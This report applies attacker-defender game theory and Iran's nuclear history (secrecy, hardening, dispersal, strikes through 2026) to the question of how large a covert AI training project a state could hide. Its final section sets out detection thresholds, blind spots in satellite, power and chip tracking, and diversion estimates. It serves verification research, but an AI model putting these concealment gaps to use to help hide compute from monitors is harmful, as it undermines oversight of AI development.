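The defender's problem is simpler when the attacker already knows the sites. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, studies a defender that divides its resources among several sites before the attacker picks one. "Blotto" games are a standard model of contests on several fronts. In Powell's version, the defender should minimize the attacker's expected gain from its best target. Suppose one plant is worth 10 to the attacker and another is worth 4, and an attack on either has a 90 percent chance of success. The attacker expects to gain 9 from the first and 3.6 from the second. The defender should spend everything on the first plant until an attack on it has a 36 percent chance of success, which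 lowers the expected gain there to 3.6 as well, and then start protecting both.

A defender also has to decide whether to publicize its defenses. Defenses can deter a rival only if the rival knows about them. *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) models a defender that can tell the truth about its defenses, lie or say nothing. Telling the truth is the best choice when the attacker already knows what kind of defender it faces and the truth costs no more to tell than a lie. Silence or lies can be better when the defender knows something important that the attacker does not, such as how valuable a site is or how well its defenses work.

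*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) extended this to repeated attacks. In one example, a site is worth either 10 or 20, and the attacker doesn't know which. If an attack costs 2, the attacker strikes in every period whatever the defender says. If it costs 6, the attacker never strikes. If it costs 4, a defender whose site is worth 10 gains by keeping its defenses secret, because the attacker can then tell that the site is the less valuable one and loses interest in the second period.

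In these examples, secrecy and deception help only when the attacker is close to undecided. Zhuang and colleagues found few cases in which either was the best choice, far fewer than their real-life frequency would suggest. They think this may be partly because their model assumes perfectly rational players.

Secrecy can also be the better choice when a government misjudges what the attacker wants. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015) found that a government that reveals its defenses may spend too much on its most valuable targets if the attacker values targets far more highly than the government believes. If the attacker values them much less than the government believes, the government may leave its less valuable targets undefended and suffer more damage. Under secrecy, the best plan gives every target some protection, so these mistakes do less harm.

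How long deception lasts depends on what the attacker can check. In Zhuang and colleagues' model, deception could work for only one period if the attacker saw the previous period's defenses, but could continue for longer if the attacker never saw them. Satellite images show most surface defenses, while equipment inside a closed building can stay hidden until someone photographs it.

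## Iran's program under attack, 2002 to 2026

Iran has tried to protect its nuclear program through secrecy, hardening and dispersal against Israel and the United States, which have excellent intelligence and powerful air forces. It began with hidden sites, then built a smaller and deeper plant, and later moved workshops and uranium into tunnels. By late 2026 bombing had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that inspectors had seen working, but nobody outside Iran could say for certain where its most valuable uranium was.

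### From Natanz to Fordow

At first Iran depended on secrecy. In the late 1990s it began testing centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a Tehran company that claimed to make clocks, and then started building a far larger enrichment plant at Natanz, in central Iran. An opposition group revealed the Natanz plant in August 2002, before any uranium had been enriched there. Iran renovated the Kalaye workshop before letting inspectors take samples in 2003, but the inspectors still found traces of highly enriched uranium, probably from secondhand Pakistani equipment.

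The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations watchdog that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. They investigated Iran's covert work from 2002 to 2015, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank founded by the former inspector David Albright. The Institute has tracked Iran's sites on satellite images for most of that period and since.

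Besides keeping Natanz secret, Iran put its main halls underground. The halls, designed for about 50,000 centrifuges, were only eight meters down, according to *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Hannah, 2022). That depth might stop a small bomb but not a large penetrating one.

The next plant, Fordow, was much smaller and much deeper, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges under 80 to 90 meters of rock. Like Natanz, it was exposed before it started operating, in 2009. Exposure had left Syria's reactor at Al Kibar defenseless, but Fordow still had the rock to protect it. Israeli officials worried that it would give the program a "zone of immunity" from their bombs, and nobody attacked it for nearly sixteen years after its exposure. The rock was only one reason for the delay, since a 2015 agreement also limited Iran's enrichment for several years.

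### Sabotage and the move into tunnels

Building the centrifuge halls at Natanz underground did not protect them from a cyberattack. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, reached the plant's control systems even though they were not connected to the internet, probably on portable drives that people carried in. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but its output of enriched uranium was soon rising again.

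An attack like this requires knowing what equipment a plant uses and how it is arranged, so keeping those details secret can protect the plant from sabotage even when its location is public.

Attackers also got explosives past the defenses. In July 2020 a blast destroyed an above-ground hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. In April 2021 an explosion cut the plant's power, and within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, higher than ever before. In June 2021 a drone attack damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, near Tehran.

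Iran responded by moving vulnerable work underground. It shifted some centrifuge manufacturing to Isfahan, about 120 kilometers south of Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security thought Iran may have done this for better security, especially if the workshops went into the tunnels there. A former inspector who had visited the tunnels confirmed that the workshops would fit. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear agency, said in April 2021 that crews were working around the clock to move sensitive halls into the mountain near Natanz.

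Outsiders had watched both sets of tunnels from an early stage. Digging at Isfahan began in September or October 2004, and the Institute for Science and International Security published *New Satellite Images Show Tunnel Construction at Esfahan Facility in Iran* in February 2005. Iran had told the IAEA that the tunnels were for storage and related activities, but the Institute thought they looked too big for storage alone. Albright and Brannan (2007) reported a tunnel two kilometers south of Natanz in *New Tunnel Construction at Mountain Adjacent to the Natanz Enrichment Complex* and judged that it was most likely meant as a shelter from bombing. In 2020, Iran began a larger and deeper complex in the same mountain, which became known as Pickaxe Mountain.

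### The strikes of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign that morning, and the inspectors still have not seen the plant.

Israel destroyed an above-ground pilot enrichment plant at Natanz and the substation that supplied the site with power. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the sudden loss of power had probably destroyed or badly damaged most of the centrifuges in the underground halls before bombs hit the halls. Israel also bombed centrifuge workshops at Karaj and in Tehran, and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

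The United States joined the attack on June 22 with weapons that Israel did not have. B-2 bombers dropped fourteen GBU-57 penetrating bombs, twelve on Fordow and two on Natanz. At Isfahan, American forces fired Tomahawk cruise missiles but did not use penetrating bombs on the tunnels. In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, Rodgers and Comstock (2026) describe the Isfahan strike as an attempt to collapse the entrances, not to damage the halls. They also note that the precision of the raid on Fordow points to very good intelligence about its layout, possibly including blueprints.

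The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists 22 nuclear facilities that Iran has declared. The agency judged that the June 2025 attacks had affected eight of them, including all three working enrichment plants (it counts Natanz as two), and had not affected thirteen others. The remaining facility is the new plant at Isfahan. Iran later said that this plant had also been attacked, but the agency does not know its exact location.

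### How much damage did the bombing do?

Within days, officials disagreed about how much damage the strikes had done. President Trump wrote that satellite images showed "monumental damage" and that "obliteration is an accurate term", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's program at only a few months. The Institute for Science and International Security later concluded that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

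| Source | Date in 2025 | Judgment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | June | Delay of a few months | Early intelligence, with low confidence |
| CIA | June | Severe damage; key sites would take years to rebuild | A secret source it called reliable |
| Grossi, IAEA | June | Severe but not total; some enrichment possible within months | Images and earlier inspections |
| Pentagon | July | Delay of one to two years | Intelligence it did not publish |
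| Institute for Science and International Security | September | Nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action at the three sites | IAEA reports |

These estimates differ partly because they refer to different tasks. Rebuilding everything at Fordow and Natanz could take years, while setting up a few hundred surviving centrifuges somewhere else might take months. No one making these estimates had inspectors inside the halls, either.

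Later evidence suggests that the plants were severely damaged. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said the country stopped enriching uranium because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) describes all three plants that had been operating as destroyed or badly damaged. In July 2026, satellite images showed little movement at Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan, according to Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026).

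That does not prove the lowest estimate wrong. Iran may have been able to restart sooner but chosen not to, because any visible repair would have invited another raid. "Obliteration" describes the centrifuge halls better than the program as a whole, which kept its uranium, many of its staff and at least one large unbombed site.

### The uranium stock

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium when the bombing began. Less than a twentieth of it, 440.9 kilograms, was enriched to 60 percent, but that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

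Most of the enrichment work was already done. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If none of those 7 are lost, reaching 60 percent means removing about 988 of the other 993 atoms, and reaching 90 percent means removing about 4 more. A plant that starts with 60 percent uranium can therefore be far smaller than Natanz and much easier to hide.

The material is also easy to hide. In the solid form in which Iran kept it, 440.9 kilograms of uranium would take up about 130 liters, less than a bathtub holds, although safe storage requires many separate containers.

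Iran had some time to move its nuclear material. On the first day of the Israeli attack, Iran's foreign minister told Grossi that the country would take special measures to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, but he did not say what those measures were.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, issued in February 2026, provides the best public evidence of where the uranium was. It places uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in the tunnels at Isfahan. The Financial Express's *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says* notes that the agency had never before reported where any of the 60 percent material was stored. A Reuters story in ThePrint adds that diplomats thought much of that material was at Isfahan, and that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of the stock had survived.

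Accounts of the tunnels' condition conflict, and nobody from outside Iran has been in to check. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* calls the complex "heavily damaged", while the Reuters story says it appears to have escaped destruction. The American missiles were aimed at the entrances, so the most likely explanation is heavy damage there and little in the halls.

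The IAEA also saw regular vehicle traffic around a tunnel entrance. By early February 2026 Iran had buried all three entrances in soil, which, according to Middle East Online's *Satellite images reveal Iran's rapid fortification of military sites*, makes both air strikes and a raid to seize the uranium more difficult. Some of the vehicles may have been there for that work. They could also have taken uranium out or brought equipment in, but the images do not show which.

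### What inspectors can still verify

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium on June 13, 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency calculated the rest from the plants' operating records. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month because a state could quickly turn it into material for a bomb. By November 2026 it had not checked Iran's for seventeen months, and it could not say how much uranium Iran had, where it was or whether enrichment had stopped.

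Inspectors had already lost access in February 2021 to the workshops that make, assemble and test centrifuges, so the IAEA does not know how many centrifuges Iran produced in the four years before the bombing. Iran also stopped applying both an agreement that let inspectors visit undeclared locations and rules that required it to report new nuclear sites as soon as it decided to build them.

Some inspections took place after June 2025. The IAEA's February report records at least one visit since then to every undamaged site except a power plant in the early stages of construction, although Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) names the Bushehr power plant as the only facility inspected in that period. Since the second war began, inspectors have visited only Bushehr. Its reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, so inspecting it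 provides no information about the 60 percent stock.

Iran argues that inspections cannot return to normal while it is under threat. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026) reports that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect. A government that expects more bombing has an obvious reason to worry about who will see inspectors' notes. Iran stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential, and complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program.

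The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling". Grossi says that Iran cannot make its legal duty to cooperate conditional on an end to threats, and that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. Both sides have a point about the other's conduct. The attacks gave Iran's remaining material a degree of secrecy it did not have when inspectors visited regularly.

### The war that began in February 2026

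Iran spent the months before the second war repairing and covering sites. Delrue (2026), in *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions*, lists a new concrete-covered chamber at an explosives testing site at Parchin, stronger entrances at Pickaxe Mountain, and buried entrances at Isfahan.

On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit command posts, air defenses, missile and drone sites, and airfields. Iran struck back across the region, including at data centers in the Gulf.

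Nuclear sites made up a small part of the damage the IAEA could see. By early March, satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz. A heavy water plant at Khondab, already damaged in the 2025 strikes, suffered severe damage in late March. At Bushehr, an attack damaged a structure about 350 meters from the working reactor.

Assessments of the result again differ. The IAEA made no major changes to its view of the program in its June report, after three months of war, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. A month earlier, the Institute for Science and International Security had found a major setback to Iran's ability to build a weapon. The Institute took into account wrecked facilities and the deaths of key personnel, according to Vilches Arguello's *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s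 Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. Both assessments can be right, because the IAEA mainly tracks nuclear material and declared plants, while the Institute also judged whether Iran could turn that material into a working bomb.

A US-Iranian memorandum of June 17 committed Iran to keep its nuclear program as it was, but it did not end the conflict. In July Trump threatened to hit Pickaxe Mountain "pretty soon, and very heavily", but apparently did not follow through, according to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026). In early September the two sides were still exchanging attacks over American strikes on Iranian oil tankers.

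By late November the fighting had eased, but there was no peace deal. On November 26 Trump said that Iran still had a chance to reach one, and named Pickaxe Mountain as a target if strikes resumed (The Jerusalem Post, *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*). A week earlier the Western powers had again asked Iran to let inspectors into the bombed sites.

### Pickaxe Mountain

Outsiders have learned much about the tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain without learning what is in it. Salehi announced the complex in 2020 as a replacement for the centrifuge assembly hall that had blown up, and photographs and radar images have recorded its construction since.

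Rodgers and Comstock divide the work into three periods. Heavy building lasted until April 2024, and a quieter phase followed. From January 2026, traffic rose on every road at once, while the radar and optical images showed less freshly exposed soil. Crews paved roads, raised and reinforced the tunnel entrances, and flattened or removed piles of excavated material. This pattern suggests Iran had mostly finished digging and was fitting out the inside.

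Iran also built a new security barrier around the mountain. *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes* (Albright and Burkhard, 2025) identified it two months before the first strikes, and Iran had completed it by September 2025. Some tunnel entrances have a U-shaped bend, which may stop a missile from flying straight in and weaken the shock wave from an explosion outside.

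The halls are probably deeper than Fordow's, but the public evidence doesn't support a firmer claim. Estimates of their depth run from 80 to 100 meters, and the lower end is no deeper than Fordow. Albright and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the halls would be deeper than Fordow's, and FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) repeats the comparison. Rodgers and Comstock warn that some estimates are based on the size of the spoil heaps, which would be the same whether the tunnels ran up, down or level.

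The site's purpose is even harder to establish. It may be the centrifuge assembly plant that Iran announced, an enrichment plant, or a replacement for the laboratories at Isfahan that turned uranium gas into metal. Israeli intelligence reportedly told Washington that Iran had moved centrifuges to the site in the fall of 2025. Rodgers and Comstock could not confirm or refute this. They saw only construction vehicles and no increase in security inside the perimeter, and inferred that the site was probably not ready to enrich uranium.

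In November Trump said the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" there, which seems to contradict the record level of building work earlier in the year. But work may have slowed after August 9, the date of the latest image in Rodgers and Comstock's study. Trump may also have meant nuclear activity, which fitting out a tunnel does not require.

FDD, a Washington think tank that favors strong pressure on Iran, called the continued work a violation of the June memorandum. Whether it is one depends on whether the mountain counts as part of the nuclear program, which Iran denies. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2025 that satellite images could not show what was happening there and that inspectors should go and see, but Iran has not let them in.

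The United States has also been preparing for the site. On February 27, the day before the war began, the Pentagon announced a construction contract for an underground weapons test site in New Mexico. CNN linked this work to planning for a possible new operation against Iran's nuclear facilities, according to TWZ's *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes*.

### The site near Behjatabad

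In November 2026, the Institute for Science and International Security drew attention to a mountain complex near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometers from both Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. The Institute's analysts used satellite images to date the first clearing of land to between December 7 and 12, 2025, less than six months after the June 2025 strikes. Images from April 2026, months before the Institute published its analysis, already showed signs of digging.

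The Jerusalem Post's *Satellite images show fast construction of underground Iran facility* quotes an estimate that the site will cover 12,000 acres, or about 49 square kilometers. This is the area inside the likely outer fence, most of it presumably open ground, so it does not indicate the size of the tunnels. The Institute called the pace of construction unusually fast even for Iran, which has built many such complexes. No published estimate gives the depth.

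The site is more likely to be for missiles, since Cook reported that it resembles Iran's missile bases. The Institute's analysts also suggested missiles or other major weapons. i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026) stresses that the images do not confirm a nuclear link, but Iran cannot convincingly disprove one without inspections.

### How secrecy, hardening and dispersal performed

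Iran could not keep its large sites secret for long. Natanz and Fordow both became public before they had enriched any uranium, and satellites photographed the later tunnels while crews were still digging. Iran has done better at hiding what is inside its sites. Even after it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, inspectors could not learn the plant's exact location or whether it held any uranium. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels.

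This kind of secrecy can draw threats. Trump threatened Pickaxe Mountain when public images could not show whether it contained any centrifuges. The public record leaves out any secret that Iran has kept, so the published evidence could look the same as it does now even if Iran had a small enrichment plant that nobody had found.

For hardening, the sites fared roughly in order of depth:

| Site | Cover overhead | Main attack | Known result |
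|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz halls | 8 m | Loss of power and two GBU-57s in 2025; entrances hit in 2026 | Destroyed or badly damaged |
| Fordow | 80–90 m | Twelve GBU-57s at ventilation shafts | Destroyed or badly damaged |
| Isfahan tunnels | No reliable public figure | Cruise missiles at entrances | Halls appear to have survived |
| Pickaxe Mountain | 80–100 m, estimated | None by late November 2026 | Still under construction |

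Depth is only part of the explanation. Fordow held centrifuges, which need power and break easily, and its attackers knew where the air shafts were. Isfahan held containers of uranium, which need neither power nor fresh air. Isfahan's depth discouraged the United States from trying penetrating bombs there, so the raid did not test whether the halls would have withstood them. Pickaxe Mountain has been under threat of attack through years of construction, but it has had little or nothing inside to protect.

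Dispersal did little to protect the enrichment plants. Inspectors had visited all three, so Israel and the United States knew where they were and hit every one within ten days. They also hit workshops in two other places. Spreading the program over known sites gave the attackers more targets, but they had enough aircraft to strike them all.

Keeping uranium away from the centrifuges worked better, because Iran could lose the plants without losing the stock. It would still need centrifuges to use the uranium in the most efficient kind of bomb. The IAEA has no count of the centrifuges Iran's workshops made after February 2021, so it cannot rule out that Iran has a few hundred in storage, enough for a small plant.

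## How large an AI project could be hidden

An AI project can hide its model weights even more easily than Iran can hide its uranium, since a copy fits on a few disk drives. The project's chips are harder to hide because they use so much electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat.

### A data center compared with a centrifuge plant

The leading AI sites are enormous. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in its profile *Google Omaha* that this Nebraska data center holds 199,000 H100-equivalents, uses 237 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $9 billion. A hidden project might make do with a twentieth of that computing power. The table compares a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents with a small centrifuge plant like those Habib and Kemp describe, which could make enough enriched uranium for roughly one bomb a year.

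| | Small centrifuge plant | AI site of 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.2 megawatts | 10 megawatts |
| Floor space | 500 square meters | About 2,000 square meters |
| Power per square meter | 400 watts | 5,000 watts |
| Cost | As little as $20 million | About $450 million, at Omaha's cost per unit of computing |
| Key equipment | Centrifuges, which most states may be able to make | Chips, which depend on a few suppliers |
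| Staff | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians | A small operating crew, plus researchers who can work elsewhere |

The AI site uses about twelve times as much power per square meter as the centrifuge plant. It uses half as much as a plant like the one at Oak Ridge, which used gaseous diffusion, the 1945 enrichment technology that centrifuges replaced.

A large AI data center can be built quickly inside a suitable existing building. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis in about four months. Reusing a building leaves less new construction visible to satellites, but the supplier of that many chips still knows who bought them.

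Staff numbers probably don't limit the size of a hidden site. By Grimes's lowest estimate, a secret known to a thousand insiders would have about a 1 percent chance of being leaked by one of them within three years, though that excludes a rival's spies.

### Why detection gets harder below 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold of about 10,000 H100-equivalents applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Outsiders can find most sites of that size, mainly because of their cooling equipment, which distinguishes a data center from other buildings in a satellite image.

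| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary packaged air conditioners | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

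Cooling towers reveal the largest of these sites because few buildings that small have them. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. At the other end of the scale, 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

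The 10-megawatt threshold rests on one test. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, software that sorts examples into categories, to recognize data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the classifier's real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better than published research.

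How well a search works also depends on how often it raises false alarms, which the detection rate does not measure. If software scans a million large buildings and wrongly flags one in a thousand, analysts have 1,000 false leads to check, which is manageable, but if it wrongly flags one in ten, they have 100,000.

Electricity records offer another way to search, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, though this probably misses many corporate and Chinese sites. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites that can use an average of 75 megawatts each. A utility can easily see a 10-megawatt load but can't tell from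 the load alone that it is an AI project.

A rival government usually can't get another country's utility records, and a site with its own generators may not appear in them. But generators can be detected from the air. In 2025 an environmental group flew over xAI's Memphis site and counted 35 gas turbines, most of them hot in thermal images, although the company had applied for permits for only 15.

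Other methods help less with the initial search. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the airspace. Intercepted communications reveal little about training because the heaviest traffic runs between chips inside the building. Ground sensors can detect the vibration of cooling machinery, even in an underground site, but only from nearby, so they can help confirm a suspected site but are impractical for searching a whole country.

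### What deliberate concealment adds

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that once a state actively hides its sites, outsiders cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They expect sites at the upper end of that range to be difficult to hide, and warn that researchers have barely studied what concealment can achieve. A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 100 megawatts, roughly the amount used by 80,000 American homes.

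A state may find it easier to hide a data center's purpose than its existence. The building and cooling equipment look much the same whether the chips inside are training a weapons-related model or serving ordinary customers. Epoch AI, which studies such sites, acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it.

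A project could also be hidden inside a site that inspectors visit. If inspectors could account for 95 percent of the work done at a data center with 200,000 H100-equivalents, the remaining 5 percent would match the capacity of a hidden site with 10,000, with no extra building or power line to photograph.

### How many chips outsiders have found

Epoch AI finds candidate sites in public sources, then checks them against permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has located data centers that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner does not always reveal where the chips are.

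Of the 4.5 million it has not traced to a company, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

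These shares understate what a government could find, because Epoch AI relies on public sources and concentrates on large sites. It told 404 Media that it may miss obscure data centers that no news story or database mentions, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing. Clymer's classifier worked on data centers of 10 megawatts, so knowing which images to examine may be harder than recognizing a data center in them.

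Smuggling shows that large numbers of chips can go missing from a supplier's records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, violating American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so direct evidence supports the lower end of the range.

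Governments may also be involved. *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026), a Romanian summary of another outlet's reporting, describes a secret campaign by China's spy agency to help Chinese companies obtain advanced chips.

Many smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centers visible in satellite images, rather than in hidden buildings. But American officials can't use sales records to trace these chips to their final owners, so a covert Chinese project could use them with less risk of exposure.

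### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend that monitors concentrate on chips because covert data centers may be hard to find. They add that a developer may be able to split training among many data centers, so no single building needs to be large. Chips are also closer to the activity an agreement would regulate, and their supply chain has few companies to watch.

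Tracking can begin with ordinary inspections. Each government declares its chips, and foreign inspectors visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately, but it requires access that governments rarely grant to rivals.

A more technical approach would verify each chip's location by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometers from the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips probably need better protection against tampering before this can work.

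Both approaches miss chips that never entered the system. But if monitors could track every new chip from the factory, they would only have to find chips made before the agreement began. A state planning to cheat would need to set chips aside before then.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger methods. To find hidden data centers, it relies on three sources that depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. States could start using these with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. The success of a whistleblower program, for example, depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

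Baker and colleagues also suggest looking for secret work at known data centers by using sensors to measure power use. Inspectors could then check whether a site's declared work accounts for all its computing. They judge that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, but that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

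A state that fears a preventive strike may never accept inspectors or tracking devices. Its rival then has to rely on satellites, spies and any records that chip suppliers will share. Those records are most useful to the United States and its allies, because their companies dominate the supply chain, but they are less useful for tracking chips that China makes itself.

### An estimate of what China could divert

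In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI development. The group has tried to estimate how much computing a government could keep out of such an agreement. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposes delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until 2040.

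The project gives an 80 percent chance that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. This assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out the monitoring plan well. A reader quotes the range from the project's supplement on covert projects in the discussion of *Plan A*, a follow-up post about further research.

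The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the full range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The 660,000 that smugglers may have brought into China by 2025 would fall within that range.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario it introduces, describes how monitors would look for chips. Most chips are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and monitors would trace the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project expects monitors to account for 98.5 percent of existing chips this way.

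That is much higher than the 78 percent that Epoch AI has traced to an owner or the 15 percent it has located. Monitors with both governments' cooperation would see sales records and inspect buildings that Epoch AI cannot, so a higher figure is plausible. But nobody has tried such a search, and sales records are least reliable for smuggled chips.

The median estimate, that China could divert 1.5 million chips, also leaves out the chance that they would be discovered later, during years of operation. At one kilowatt each, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would draw 1,500 megawatts. No single hidden site could plausibly supply that much power, so the chips would have to be spread over many sites.

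### How much slower a hidden project would run

A project with only a small share of the world's chips would move much more slowly. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress keeps accelerating. The group's best guess in *Plan A* is that a project with a tenth of the computing for research would go through this process six times more slowly, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

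If a second tenfold cut in computing slowed a project by the same ratio, a project with a hundredth of the computing would be 36 times slower. An intelligence explosion that took an open project six months would take the hidden one 18 years, with an interval of 6 to 32 years. This is only an extrapolation, but it is consistent with Alexander's report that the project expects the hidden 1.5 percent to need more than a decade.

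Chips also wear out, while enriched uranium can sit in a tunnel for decades. If a tenth of a hidden project's chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, about a third would still work after ten years, and those would be far less efficient than new chips.

The estimate is uncertain, and the project's members had different intuitions about covert projects. Most of their uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. A hidden project could also skip much of the work by stealing a rival's model weights. Another shortcut is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The scenario assumes that both governments eventually become confident they can prevent weight theft. If they are wrong, a shortage of chips will slow the hidden project's research but may not stop it from running a model as good as its rival's.

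### What better algorithms change

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability, so a project can do more without becoming easier to find. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, these are the times that sites of different sizes need:

| Operations in the training run | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
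|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 10 months | 1 month |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about ten months. A site a tenth of that size, with cooling equipment like a hotel's or a supermarket's, could complete a run of 10^25 operations in the same time.

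The people running a hidden site would also need to know which training methods work. Developers use a lot of computing power on experiments and failed attempts before they settle on a method for the final run. A small site is much better suited to repeating a known method than to discovering a new one.

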